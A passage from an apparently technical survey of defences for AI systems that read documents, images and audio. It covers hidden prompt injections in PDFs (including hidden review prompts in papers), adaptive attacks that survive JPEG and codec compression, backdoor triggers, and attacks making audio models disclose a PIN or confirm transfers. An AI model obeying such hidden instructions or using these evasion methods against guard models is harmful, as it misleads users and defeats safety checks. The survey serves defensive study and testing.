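- Reading order: the file stores the text in a different order from the one on the page, so a table's entries can end up in the wrong rows.
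- Font decoding: information about a font is missing, and programs guess the characters differently.

Only the second group involves hidden text. In the others, a filter that removes invisible words has nothing to remove.

Liu and Ming built harmless test documents and, in March 2026, submitted them to seven commercial AI services. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the 25 differences, meaning that at least one of ten attempts produced an answer based on text that was not on the page. In 161 of the 169 vulnerable combinations of service, difference and task, at least eight attempts succeeded. When the researchers removed the differences from the files, none of 1,260 runs produced the false answer.

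The model mattered less than the software that prepared the document. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 differences through OpenAI's own interface and to 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Three Anthropic models of quite different ability were vulnerable to the same 15. The test documents contained false facts rather than commands, so these figures do not measure how often a model would obey a hidden instruction.

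Hidden instructions have turned up in real documents. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported on 17 preprints, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) analysed 18 such manuscripts. The hidden text in ten of them contained only a demand for a positive review, and in three it included a detailed outline for one. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, also found hidden instructions in CVs and theses.

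*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) confirmed that tools which extract text from the PDF source pass hidden instructions on as ordinary text. It is less clear that the authors who hid them gained much, because *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that a general hidden instruction raised AI review scores only modestly.

Better evidence that hidden text reaches models in everyday use comes from ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Its organisers hid instructions in every submitted paper telling a model to include two particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews written using language models by 506 people who had agreed not to use them. The conference rejected 497 papers as a result. In tests before the deadline, most models followed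 the instructions more than 80% of the time. The organisers acknowledge that the method is easy to get around and catches mainly careless reviewers.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, did something similar in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the hidden instructions because he sometimes converts papers to Word before reviewing them. He initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted them.

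In these cases, a guard model that reads extracted text receives the same words as the main model, while a person viewing the file sees different content. The extracted text includes the hidden sentence but does not show that it was hidden. This information matters because a paper about prompt injection may quote the same sentence openly. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) found that PromptGuard, a guard model trained to detect prompt injection, missed many attacks when it received only extracted text.

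Thienpreecha and Subramanian's own detector combines the text with evidence from the file, such as font size and position. On 2,919 test documents, it reached an F1 score of 0.960 out of 1, a measure that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms. However, software had generated all the documents from 14 templates. A simple text classifier scored perfectly on them but failed audits that checked whether it relied on shortcuts, so high scores on this test are weak evidence that a detector would work on documents from elsewhere. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that their detector would work reliably on new kinds of attack.

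### Flattening, stripping and comparing

The most dependable fix is to flatten the file, which means converting it to one plain rendering and discarding the original. The check, the model and the person must all receive that rendering. If a service flattens only the check's copy and delivers the original upload, an HDR attack still works.

Flattening a transparent picture means blending it with a fixed background. This takes little computation, but a logo flattened onto white then shows a white box when someone places it on a dark page. Deleting the alpha channel would be worse, because ordinary pictures can have meaningless colours stored in their transparent areas.

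For HDR photos, the service can strip the gain map. The standard picture remains usable because the format was designed to be backward compatible. Users lose the brighter highlights, which matters to a photo-sharing platform but hardly to a bank that receives pictures of bills. Alternatively, the service can convert every upload to a single HDR rendering and check that, but the check must then be able to interpret HDR.

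Flattening a PDF means converting its pages to images. The file can then no longer be searched or read aloud by a screen reader unless the service adds a new text layer from OCR, which makes [errors of its own](#text-inside-images-ocr-filters-and-models-that-read-pixels). Rendering and OCR are also slow. On Liu and Ming's computer, they took over 20 seconds per document, or more than two days for 10,000 documents.

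None of the 25 differences affected Gemini's web chat in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, which suggests that it was reading page images. At 120 pages, 21 of them affected it, so a test with only short files would have missed the problem. Liu and Ming suspect that the service switches to text extraction for long documents to save money, and it does not tell the user.

Page images also protect a model only from text that a person cannot see. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes turning ordinary untrusted text into images too, because models are less likely to follow instructions in that form. In its measurements, this at most doubled the total cost, but models can misread identifiers and code in images, and the method does not help with content that is already an image. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* (2026) found that the protection depends heavily on legibility. In one kind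 of attack, increasing either the type size or the resolution made models follow the instructions more often, by over 25 percentage points. Coarser images made models follow them less often, but also lowered the score for answering questions about harmless documents from 48.7 to 42.2.

An operator who wants to keep the original features can compare the renderings and reject files in which they disagree. Checking each rendering separately for harmful content is not enough, because the renderings can show two different email addresses that are both harmless, only one of which is correct. For HDR photos, Shen and colleagues remove overall differences in brightness and compare the remaining structure and colour area by area. They use the largest local disagreement as the score, so that a small edit is not averaged out. Their detector caught all 600 attack files. When they altered individual characters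 to evade it, only one of 100 cases succeeded.

The detector also flagged one of 134 genuine phone photos, or 0.75%. At that rate, a platform that receives a million HDR photos a day would have about 7,500 false alarms daily. Stripping the gain map from flagged photos instead of blocking them would make those errors much less annoying.

A transparent picture has to be checked against every plausible background. Xia and Chen's detector blends each picture with 256 shades of grey and compares the spread of brightness in the results with that in the stored colours. It correctly classified all 1,000 attacks and 1,000 ordinary pictures. They argue that changing an attack to evade the detector would make the hidden picture visible, but they did not test attacks designed to evade it. If the service controls the background, it can blend the picture with that background once, which is simpler and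 takes less computation.

Comparing all of a PDF's extracted text with the visible page requires the same slow rendering and OCR as flattening, so Murray's PhantomLint first searches the extracted text for phrases that resemble instructions to a model. It then renders only those parts of the page and uses OCR to check whether the words are visible. It found the hidden text in all 26 test documents and raised false alarms on about 0.092% of 3,402 documents. But PhantomLint would never compare a replaced price or an altered name with the page, because neither looks like an instruction.

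Liu and Ming instead search the file for structures that can make its extracted text differ from the displayed page, whatever the words are. Their scanner takes less than 0.3 seconds per document, but it raised high-confidence font warnings for 6.81% of 4,722 academic papers. All 30 they inspected were harmless, mostly by-products of the typesetting system TeX. They recommend using the scanner to choose which documents to render and compare, not to block documents outright.

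## JPEG compression as a defence and the perturbations that survive it

Flattening a file gives the check, the model and the person the same picture, but does not help if an attacker has altered the pixels themselves to mislead the model. Such alterations are usually faint, and JPEG, the most common lossy codec for photographs, discards faint detail. Researchers therefore proposed compressing every picture again before passing it to a model. Whether this works depends mostly on one rounding step in the codec.

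### How JPEG decides what to discard

A JPEG encoder works in five stages:

1. Colour conversion: it turns the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value (0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B) and two colour values. Many encoders then halve the resolution of the colour values, because people notice colour detail less.
2. Blocks: it cuts the picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. Cosine transform: it rewrites the 64 values in a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient measures how strongly the block contains one particular wave pattern, from a flat shade to a fine checkerboard.
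4. Quantisation: it divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number.
5. Packing: it stores the whole numbers compactly, without further loss.

For a block of brightness values p(x, y), with 128 subtracted from each, the coefficients are

JPEG computes each discrete cosine transform coefficient of an 8×8 block as F(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ p(x, y) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16), summed over all 64 pixels.

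Here u and v run from 0 to 7 and give the fineness of the pattern across and down the block. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for every other value. A decoder could reverse this formula and recover the block almost exactly, so the transform itself loses next to nothing. The loss comes from quantisation. With a step of q, the decoder turns a coefficient F into

q · round(F / q).

JPEG uses larger quantisation steps for finer patterns because, as *Feature Distillation* (2018) explains, the eye is less sensitive to high frequencies than to low ones. In the standard's example table for brightness, the steps range from 10 to 121. Common software uses that table unchanged at a quality setting of 50, halves the steps at 75 and cuts them to a fifth at 90.

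Suppose the quantisation step is 16 and a coefficient is 35. Dividing gives 2.19, which rounds to 2, so the decoder returns 32. If an attacker adds 4, the coefficient becomes 39, or 2.44 steps, which still rounds to 2, so the decoder still returns 32. If the attacker adds 6 instead, the coefficient becomes 41, or 2.56 steps, which rounds to 3, so the decoder returns 48, which is 16 higher than without the attack.

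JPEG rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size q, which erases some changes and enlarges others. These effects can cancel out on average. If a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of q, a change of size d, smaller than q, crosses a rounding boundary with probability d/q and then becomes a change of q. The average change after compression is therefore (d/q) · q = d, the same as before. JPEG is much better at erasing fine texture in smooth areas, where the coefficients lie close to zero and the steps are large. For example, if a coefficient is 3 and the step is 100, an attacker has to add at least 47 to change the rounded value.

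### The case for recompression

The idea of using JPEG compression as a defence goes back to *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016). They started from the fact that image classifiers are trained almost entirely on JPEG files. These files make up a small part of all possible images, and a perturbation computed pixel by pixel will almost certainly move an image outside that part. Compressing the image again might bring it back.

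To test this, they raised or lowered every pixel of an image by a fixed number of levels out of 255, in whichever direction increased the classifier's error, and then recompressed the image at JPEG quality 75. The classifier, a network called OverFeat, labelled 58% of the original images correctly.

| Change per pixel | Accuracy before recompression | Accuracy after recompression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 23% | 48% |
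| 5 levels | 11% | 26% |
| 10 levels | 9% | 17% |

A control experiment ruled out the simplest explanation for JPEG's effect, that any added noise would have disrupted the attack. Dziugaite and her colleagues took the changes that JPEG had made to each image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the altered image. Accuracy fell to 7%, so it mattered where JPEG made its changes. They could not explain why JPEG reversed the small alterations. Even the largest alterations were barely visible, so they concluded that JPEG compression was far from a solution.

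Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. The cosine transform preserves the total squared size of a change, so altering all 64 pixels in a block by one level moves a typical coefficient by about 1. At quality 75 the quantisation steps range from 5 to about 60, and rounding removes most changes of 1. Altering the pixels by ten levels moves a typical coefficient by about 10, which is more than half a step for many of the coarser patterns.

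*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that both codecs raised accuracy against two simple attacks, mainly by suppressing high frequencies, and that the newer JPEG2000 did better. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) compared JPEG with several other image-processing methods. They argued that the strongest methods would be hard to get around because they involved random choices and non-differentiable steps. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by attackers with partial knowledge of the system and 90% of those by attackers with no inside knowledge.

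### Attacking through a step with no slope

The argument about differentiation depends on how attackers find their alterations. An attacker with access to a model can compute its gradient, which shows how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would move the model towards the wrong answer. The attacker's program changes the pixels slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

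Rounding breaks this procedure. Moving a coefficient from 35 to 35.1 leaves the decoded value at 32, so the slope there is zero. The slope is zero everywhere else too, except at the rounding boundaries, where the value jumps and the slope is undefined. The program gets no direction to follow and stops. A researcher may then conclude that the defence is strong, although a successful attack may well exist.

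Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that this false impression was common, and how to test for it. For JPEG they used the straight-through gradient. If g is recompression and f is the model, then g(x) is close to x, because a useful codec returns nearly the same picture. The slope of g is therefore roughly 1 overall, even though it is zero at almost every single point. This gives the approximation

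∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the compressed picture g(x).

The program compresses the picture before passing it to the model but ignores the compression when it computes the gradient. In the example above, the coefficient is 35 and the model receives 32. The gradient at 32 indicates that a higher value would help the attacker, so the program raises the coefficient to 36, then 37, and so on. The decoded value stays at 32 until the coefficient passes 40, then jumps to 48. Each gradient is only approximately right, so the search takes more rounds than it would without compression.

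Random choices call for a second technique, expectation over transformation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make alterations that survive changes such as a new camera angle. The attacker looks for the alteration δ that solves

min over δ of E_t[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)],

with δ kept too small for a person to notice. Here t is a transformation drawn at random from those the operator might apply, such as JPEG at various quality settings. The attacker wants the answer y, and L measures how far the model's answer is from it. E_t is the average over all the possible transformations. In practice the program estimates the average from a few random draws in each round, which works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. An alteration that works at only one quality setting contributes little to the average, so the search favours alterations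 that work at most settings.

Athalye and colleagues tested a defence that resized each picture to a random size and added random borders. Its inventors had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Expectation over transformation reduced that to zero. Combined with a second technique, it also reduced accuracy to zero against the strongest of the defences proposed by Guo and colleagues, and the classifier gave the label the attackers wanted every time. Athalye and colleagues report no separate figure for JPEG, which was only a baseline in that comparison.

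Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference. Seven depended on misleading gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacked images until it classifies them correctly. Neither blocked the gradient, and the attacks could not push the accuracy of either below what had been claimed. The protection was still modest, since the better of the two kept 47% accuracy on small pictures under attack.

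Anyone testing a defence can look for symptoms of the same problem:

- A crude attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Larger alterations do not raise the attack success rate.
- The attack still sometimes fails when it may alter the picture without limit.

The last symptom is the clearest, because an attacker with no limit can simply replace the whole picture.

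### Attacks that took no account of JPEG

Researchers still test recompression as a defence, now on guard models and on agents that operate computers. Most of them use attacks that were not designed to survive JPEG compression, which should be easier to stop.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, researchers with full access to Llama Guard 3 Vision altered harmless images to make it raise false alarms, and paired them with requests that a real user might make. The guard model raised a false alarm in 78.4% of cases. Recompressing the images at JPEG quality 75 lowered this only to 71.2%, while blurring lowered it to 67.0% and averaging neighbouring pixels to 61.4%. The alterations had moved each image towards features that many unsafe pictures share in the guard model's internal representation. The researchers infer that the effect does not depend only on fragile fine detail, and the results fit that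 reading. However, they do not report how the three filters affected verdicts on unaltered pictures, so it is unknown whether the filters made those verdicts less accurate.

Their other results suggest that a better remedy is to block a picture only when two different guard models flag it. Images made to fool one guard model fooled a different one in only 0.7% to 3.7% of cases, so this would avoid nearly all of these false alarms, at least until attackers started optimising against both models. But it would also let through any unsafe picture that either model missed.

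JPEG compression at quality 75 stopped most of the attacks in *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026), which targeted two models that take a screenshot and an instruction and return the point to click. The attacks altered the screenshot so that the click either missed the correct button or field or landed on another one the attacker chose.

| Model and goal of the attack | Success without JPEG | Success after JPEG |
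|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, any wrong click | 75.07% | 19.61% |
| OS-Atlas, click on a chosen element | 44.86% | 4.55% |
| UGround, any wrong click | 72.93% | 16.83% |
| UGround, click on a chosen element | 62.67% | 3.75% |

Ran and Zhao allowed alterations twice as large as those in the guard model test, yet JPEG removed more of their effect, so the size of an alteration does not determine whether it survives. The attack on the guard model may have been sturdier because it had to work with many different requests and drew on many unsafe pictures. Forcing a chosen click also requires getting several digits right, whereas a false alarm requires only one wrong verdict. Neither study tested these explanations. Ran and Zhao note that their results do not establish that JPEG protects against an attacker who includes it in the optimisation.

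Some attacks use visible changes to an image rather than faint ones. In *VisualJevBench*, Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a model that answers questions about an image with a probability, a choice, a score or a box around an object. They added misleading captions, arrows and markers to images, or rotated and distorted them, while keeping the correct answer the same. They then applied four kinds of processing to images that had fooled the model: JPEG compression, median filtering, resizing and reducing the number of colours. These stopped between 17.77% and 28.00% of the attacks on average.

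The defence could not be expected to do much better. JPEG preserves the large, high-contrast shapes that make up a caption or an arrow because people want to see them, and compression cannot turn a rotated picture upright. The 28% figure also overstates how well the defence works, because the test included only successful attacks, so any change in the model's answer could count in the defence's favour, and none of the attacks took the processing into account. The median filter stopped the most attacks, but it also turned 13.89% of the correct boxes on ordinary images into wrong ones. Operators need to deal with visible text by [reading it](#text-inside-images-ocr-filters-and-models-that-read-pixels), since they cannot filter it out as noise.

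### Attacks that expected compression

*DRIFT* (2026) gives the most direct comparison between attacks optimised with and without JPEG compression. The study placed a small adversarial patch in the camera view of robots controlled by vision-language models and measured how much less often the robots completed their tasks. At JPEG quality 75 and above, the attack still cut successes by 75% to 100% in two of the task groups. At quality 50, an attack optimised without JPEG cut them by only 2%, but including JPEG in the optimisation raised this to 28.7%.

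The adaptive attack was 14 times as effective as the naive one, but still much weaker than an attack on an unprotected robot. The 28.7% figure comes from one attack method, and a better one could raise it.

Keeping the quality setting secret offers limited protection. According to *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024), an earlier attack by Shin and Song worked only if the attacker knew the setting. Averaging over many settings removes that requirement. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses this averaging to alter personal photos so that image generators cannot learn a face from them, even after a website compresses the photos at an unknown setting. It reports a survival rate of 91.3%, but tested only four images. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) has a similar aim and spreads the alteration over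 all frequencies, so that some of it remains whichever frequencies JPEG suppresses. Its alterations still spoiled the training of image classifiers across a wide range of quality settings.

Research on backdoors shows the largest gap between naive and prepared attackers. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. The model behaves normally unless a picture contains a particular trigger, in which case it gives the attacker's answer. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested three triggers that people cannot easily notice. After compression with a neural-network codec, the triggers worked in 12.53%, 44.17% and 77.58% of cases on a standard set of small pictures. The trigger that worked most often bends the picture slightly instead of adding fine noise.

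The researchers then assumed that the attacker compresses the poisoned pictures before publishing them. An encoder can use more data for some parts of a picture than for others, and any ordinary decoder can still open the file. When the encoder used more data for the parts that held the trigger, all three triggers worked in more than 94% of cases. A new kind of trigger, which consists only of a pattern of slightly sharper and blurrier areas, worked every time.

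Most of these tests used codecs other than JPEG, but one experiment recompressed pictures of traffic signs as JPEG files. At quality 75, the success rate of the weakest old trigger fell back to 17.87%, even though the first encoder had protected it. The new triggers still worked in 88.87% to 95.65% of cases, depending on the pattern, and in at least 73% at quality 50. Recompressing a downloaded dataset is therefore worth doing against older triggers, but it does not make the dataset safe. A detector that looked for unusual frequencies correctly classified 71.0% to 86.9% of the pictures when trained on the same pattern. When trained on a different pattern, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

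JPEG compression sometimes stops even attackers who have prepared for it. *Control Your View* (2026) describes an attack that makes neural-network codecs reconstruct a different picture from the one they received, and tests JPEG at quality 90 as a defence for four such codecs. When the optimisation included JPEG, the attack succeeded against one codec, though less well than before, barely succeeded against a second, and failed against the other two. These failures are encouraging but weak evidence of safety because, as Athalye and colleagues note, a defender has to show that no method of attack works.

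All of this assumes that the attacker alters the image before it is compressed. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) considers an attacker who alters it afterwards, so the changes don't have to survive compression. A service that compresses photos in its phone app and accepts the app's output without further processing is vulnerable to this attack.

### What recompression is worth

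When attackers did not account for JPEG compression, applying it at quality 75 reduced their success. The reduction ranged from a tenth for attacks that caused false alarms in the guard model to more than nine-tenths for attacks that caused chosen clicks, and an operator cannot tell in advance where a new attack will fall in that range. Against attackers who prepare for JPEG, the defence offers at best the partial protection reported in *DRIFT*, and at worst it fails, as did the defences that Athalye and colleagues tested. The operator of an open model such as Llama Guard 3 Vision should assume that attackers are prepared, because anyone can download the model and compute its gradients with a JPEG step in front.

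The price depends heavily on the model. In Ran and Zhao's test, JPEG lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on unaltered screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25%, which is 63 more failures in 1,272 tasks. UGround went from 88.29% to 87.50%, or 10 more failures. Every user pays this price, whereas the benefit arises only when someone attacks. Let p be the share of screenshots that an attacker has altered, and count every wrong click as equally bad. For tasks that OS-Atlas originally got right, recompression breaks even when

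0.7507p = 0.0588(1 − p) + 0.1961p,

where 0.0588 is 63 divided by the 1,071 tasks it got right. The solution is p ≈ 0.096. Attackers would have to alter almost one screenshot in ten before recompression reduced the total number of wrong clicks. For UGround the same calculation gives about one in sixty. Attacks are probably rarer than that on most services, but a click that an attacker has chosen, on a payment button for instance, can cost far more than a random miss.

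An agent's operator can avoid some of the accuracy loss from recompression by running the model on both the original and the recompressed screenshot, and asking the user to confirm whenever the two clicks land on different elements. Ordinary tasks keep their original accuracy, but the check doubles the computation and leads to some unnecessary questions. An attacker who anticipates this check can still make both versions produce the same wrong click.

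The safety check and the model should both receive the recompressed picture. If only the check does, an attacker can look for a picture that is harmless after compression but harmful before it. Before relying on JPEG compression for security, the operator should also test it with attacks that use the straight-through gradient and a range of quality settings.

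## Audio codecs and attacks built to pass through them

Audio codecs round numbers as JPEG does, but how coarsely they round depends on an estimate of what a listener can hear. A good codec should therefore remove any alteration too faint to hear, and early experiments seemed to confirm this. Later attacks survived compression by altering the parts of a sound that codecs keep, which usually caused audible distortion.

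### What MP3, AAC and Opus keep

MP3 and AAC split each short stretch of sound into hundreds of narrow frequency bands. They rely on masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. For each part of the spectrum, the encoder estimates a masking threshold, the level below which listeners will not notice added noise. It then rounds the values in that part just finely enough to keep the rounding noise under the threshold.

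Rounding to multiples of a step q adds noise with an average power of about q²/12. Halving the step takes one more bit per value and cuts the noise power to a quarter, which is 6 decibels (dB). The encoder therefore needs roughly

bits per value = (S − M) / 6,

where S is the level of the sound in that part of the spectrum and M is the masking threshold, both in decibels. If S is below M, the encoder can leave that part out.

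Suppose a vowel reaches 66 dB in one part of the spectrum, where the threshold is 48 dB. The encoder uses three bits per value there, which leaves rounding noise at about 48 dB. In another part, where the threshold is 36 dB, a 30 dB hiss gets no bits and disappears, along with any alteration an attacker has hidden in it. A 30 dB alteration underneath the vowel is 18 dB fainter than the rounding noise, which may well drown it out. To stand out, it has to exceed 48 dB, which is about where listeners begin to hear it.

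If a codec removed everything listeners can't hear, only audible attacks would survive it. Real codecs only estimate what listeners can hear, and at high bitrates they have enough spare bits to keep inaudible detail too.

Opus combines two methods. For speech at low bitrates, it predicts each sample from earlier ones and encodes the error. For music and at higher bitrates, it splits the sound into bands, stores the energy of each band and divides the remaining bits among the bands largely by fixed rules. At the lowest bitrates it also drops high frequencies.

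### How neural codecs encode sound

A neural codec learns from recordings which parts of a sound to keep. In EnCodec, which Meta released in 2022, one network turns each 75th of a second of sound into a vector of 128 numbers. A quantiser replaces the vector with entries from codebooks, which are fixed lists of vectors learned in training. A second network turns these entries back into sound.

The quantiser works in stages, which Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, write as

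q_k = the entry of codebook k closest to r_k, and r_(k+1) = r_k − q_k,

where r₁ is the first network's output. Take a vector of only two numbers, (0.9, 0.4). If the closest entry in the first codebook is (1, 0), the remainder is (−0.1, 0.4). If the closest entry to that in the second codebook is (0, 0.5), the decoder receives the sum, (1, 0.5), which is off by 0.1 in each number. A third codebook would reduce the error further.

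Each EnCodec codebook has 1,024 entries, so each choice of entry takes 10 bits. With six codebooks and 75 vectors a second, that makes 4.5 kilobits a second (kbps). An alteration that leaves every choice unchanged does not appear in the decoded audio. More codebooks preserve speech better, but they remove fewer alterations.

### The case for compression as a defence

In *ADAGIO*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, would transcribe a phrase of the attacker's choosing. The attack succeeded in 92.45% of 500 cases, but in none after the recordings were compressed with MP3 or the telephone codec AMR. The researchers reasoned that both codecs are designed to discard what people cannot hear, which includes the changes made by the attack.

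In tests by Das and colleagues, MP3 compression removed the attacker's phrase but did not bring back the speaker's words. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words per word spoken and so can exceed 1, was 0.369 on ordinary recordings and 1.287 under attack. Compression lowered the rate under attack only to 0.780. Das and colleagues left out attackers who prepare for compression, because they considered such attacks prohibitively slow and often unsuccessful. But *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the source of the attack they used, had already described alterations that survived MP3. Carlini and Wagner made these using the straight-through gradient, and they had to be about 15 dB larger, or 5.6 times the amplitude, than alterations not made to survive compression.

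Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, found a much smaller benefit with another recogniser, ESPnet. Their attack raised the share of wrong characters from 17.8% to 62.2%, and MP3 compression at 24 kbps brought it down to 57.4%. They argued that MP3 acts specifically on adversarial noise, because compression made recognition worse when they added ordinary noise instead. That is a fair inference, but compression also does damage, raising the error rate from 19.1% to 29.1% on recordings with only faint white noise.

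Neural codecs looked more promising as a defence. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) describes a noise that made the audio language model Qwen2-Audio respond as if it had heard "Hey Qwen". The noise worked even when played from a laptop and recorded on a phone. Passing the sound through EnCodec at 12 kbps or less stopped the attack every time. At 24 kbps, the original file still worked in half of the runs, while the phone recording failed in all of them.

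Sadasivan and colleagues called EnCodec the most effective defence they tried, but they tested it with one phrase on one model, in ten runs per setting. They also expected attackers to adapt. Their own attack noise had at first failed when they shifted it in time, but it worked once they included such shifts in its design.

Prescott and colleagues compared neural and older codecs on 1,000 recordings. The attack was designed to cause as many errors as possible in one of two speech recognisers, and did not account for compression.

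| Processing | Word errors, Whisper | Word errors, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no codec | 5.25% | 3.94% |
| Attack, no codec | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| Attack, MP3 at 8 kbps | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Attack, Opus at 4.5 kbps | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| Attack, EnCodec at 4.5 kbps | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| Attack, Mimi (another neural codec) at 4.4 kbps | 8.94% | 5.17% |

At very low bitrates, compressing the attacked audio with MP3 or Opus caused wav2vec 2.0 to make more errors than the attack alone. The neural codecs did better than MP3 and Opus on both recognisers. They worked best with an intermediate number of codebooks, because too few degraded the speech and too many preserved the attack.

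That advantage largely disappeared when the attacker prepared for the codec. The straight-through gradient works well against JPEG but does not account for how a neural codec chooses between codebook entries, so testing only with this gradient can make the defence look stronger than it is. Prescott and colleagues obtained a stronger attack by approximating that choice with a smooth blend of nearby entries.

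### Comparing transcripts before and after processing

Compression can also help detect attacks. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes a recording before and after processing it, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. The idea is that mild processing doesn't change the transcript of ordinary speech but usually changes that of an adversarial example. The method doesn't have to recover the speaker's words, which both Das and colleagues and Andronic and colleagues did with only partial success.

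Hussain and colleagues tried five kinds of processing, none of them a standard audio codec. Three were simple: lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, rounding the samples more coarsely, and reducing very low and very high frequencies. The other two rebuilt the sound from a compact description of speech, either only the energy in a set of frequency bands (a Mel spectrogram) or a mathematical model of the vocal tract (linear predictive coding).

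| Processing | Accuracy, unprepared attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and restore sampling rate | 100% | 50.0% |
| Coarser rounding | 98.5% | 50.0% |
| Frequency filter | 99.5% | 50.0% |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 86.0% |

The adaptive attack searched for an alteration that produced the attacker's phrase both before and after processing. Against this attack, the three simple methods did no better than guessing. The alterations were 33 to 44 dB quieter than the speech. Quiet room noise is about 31 dB below a person talking, so a listener could easily miss the alterations.

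To defeat the last two methods, Hussain and colleagues had to raise the alterations to within 15 to 17 dB of the speech, more than 25 times the amplitude needed against an unprotected recogniser. An attacker has to change features of the speech that these methods preserve, and listeners tend to hear such changes. This trade-off is expected from masking and is better evidence for the defence than its perfect scores against attacks not designed to overcome it. However, the evidence comes from only 100 recordings and one recogniser, DeepSpeech.

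The check requires transcribing each recording twice, which can be done in parallel, and added less than a second of other processing per recording in testing. It was less accurate when the attacker only wanted to garble the transcript, at between 83% and 92%, even though the attacker had not prepared for the check.

### An attack on what codecs preserve

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) describes CodecAttack, which alters EnCodec's internal representation of a recording instead of the sound wave. The attack is based on the idea that a codec has to keep part of a sound, so an alteration confined to that part should survive compression. The result is an ordinary sound file, so the target doesn't have to use EnCodec.

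EnCodec's decoder can produce only the kinds of sound it learned to reproduce. Even random changes to the numbers it decodes gave sounds with 92–93% of their energy below 4 kHz, where speech codecs use most of their bits. The attack's alterations had 88.4% of their energy in that range, compared with 70.1% for a conventional attack on the sound wave.

Roh and colleagues tested three scenarios:

- Banking: a voice agent confirms a transfer or discloses a PIN.
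- Job interviews: a screening agent strongly recommends a poorly qualified candidate.
- Music: a classifier labels a track as made by humans, or reports no copyright match.

An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's text appeared word for word in the model's output. The average success rate on Opus at moderate bitrates was 85.5%, but results varied widely. The results at 128 kbps were as follows:

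| Scenario | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 88.0% | 82.0% | 48.0% |
| Interview in English | 88.0% | 84.0% | 36.0% |
| Interview in Mandarin | 29.2% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Music made by AI | 100% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Music copyright | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CodecAttack was compared with a conventional attack on the sound wave, trained in the same way and with alterations of about the same loudness. The comparison covered only Qwen2-Audio in the banking scenario. The conventional attack succeeded in at most 26% of cases, while CodecAttack reached 80% to 88% on Opus at 64 kbps and above.

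Roh and colleagues conclude that the difference in success comes from where the audio is altered. Their results only partly support this. The conventional attack succeeded in 24% of cases at 64 kbps and 26% at 192 kbps. If compression had been the main obstacle, tripling the bitrate should have helped more. The comparison does not include uncompressed audio, so the conventional attack may simply have been weak at the permitted loudness. They also write that no earlier attack had been shown to survive compression, but Carlini and Wagner's attack on a speech recogniser had survived MP3 compression eight years earlier.

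Altering the right part of the sound was not enough at low bitrates. Roh and colleagues also trained the attack over several Opus bitrates, a form of expectation over transformation. Without that step, its success rate in tests of AI-music detection on Qwen2-Audio fell to 0% at 32 kbps and below, whereas the full attack reached up to 60%. Even an alteration made in one codec's representation of sound does not automatically survive compression by another codec.

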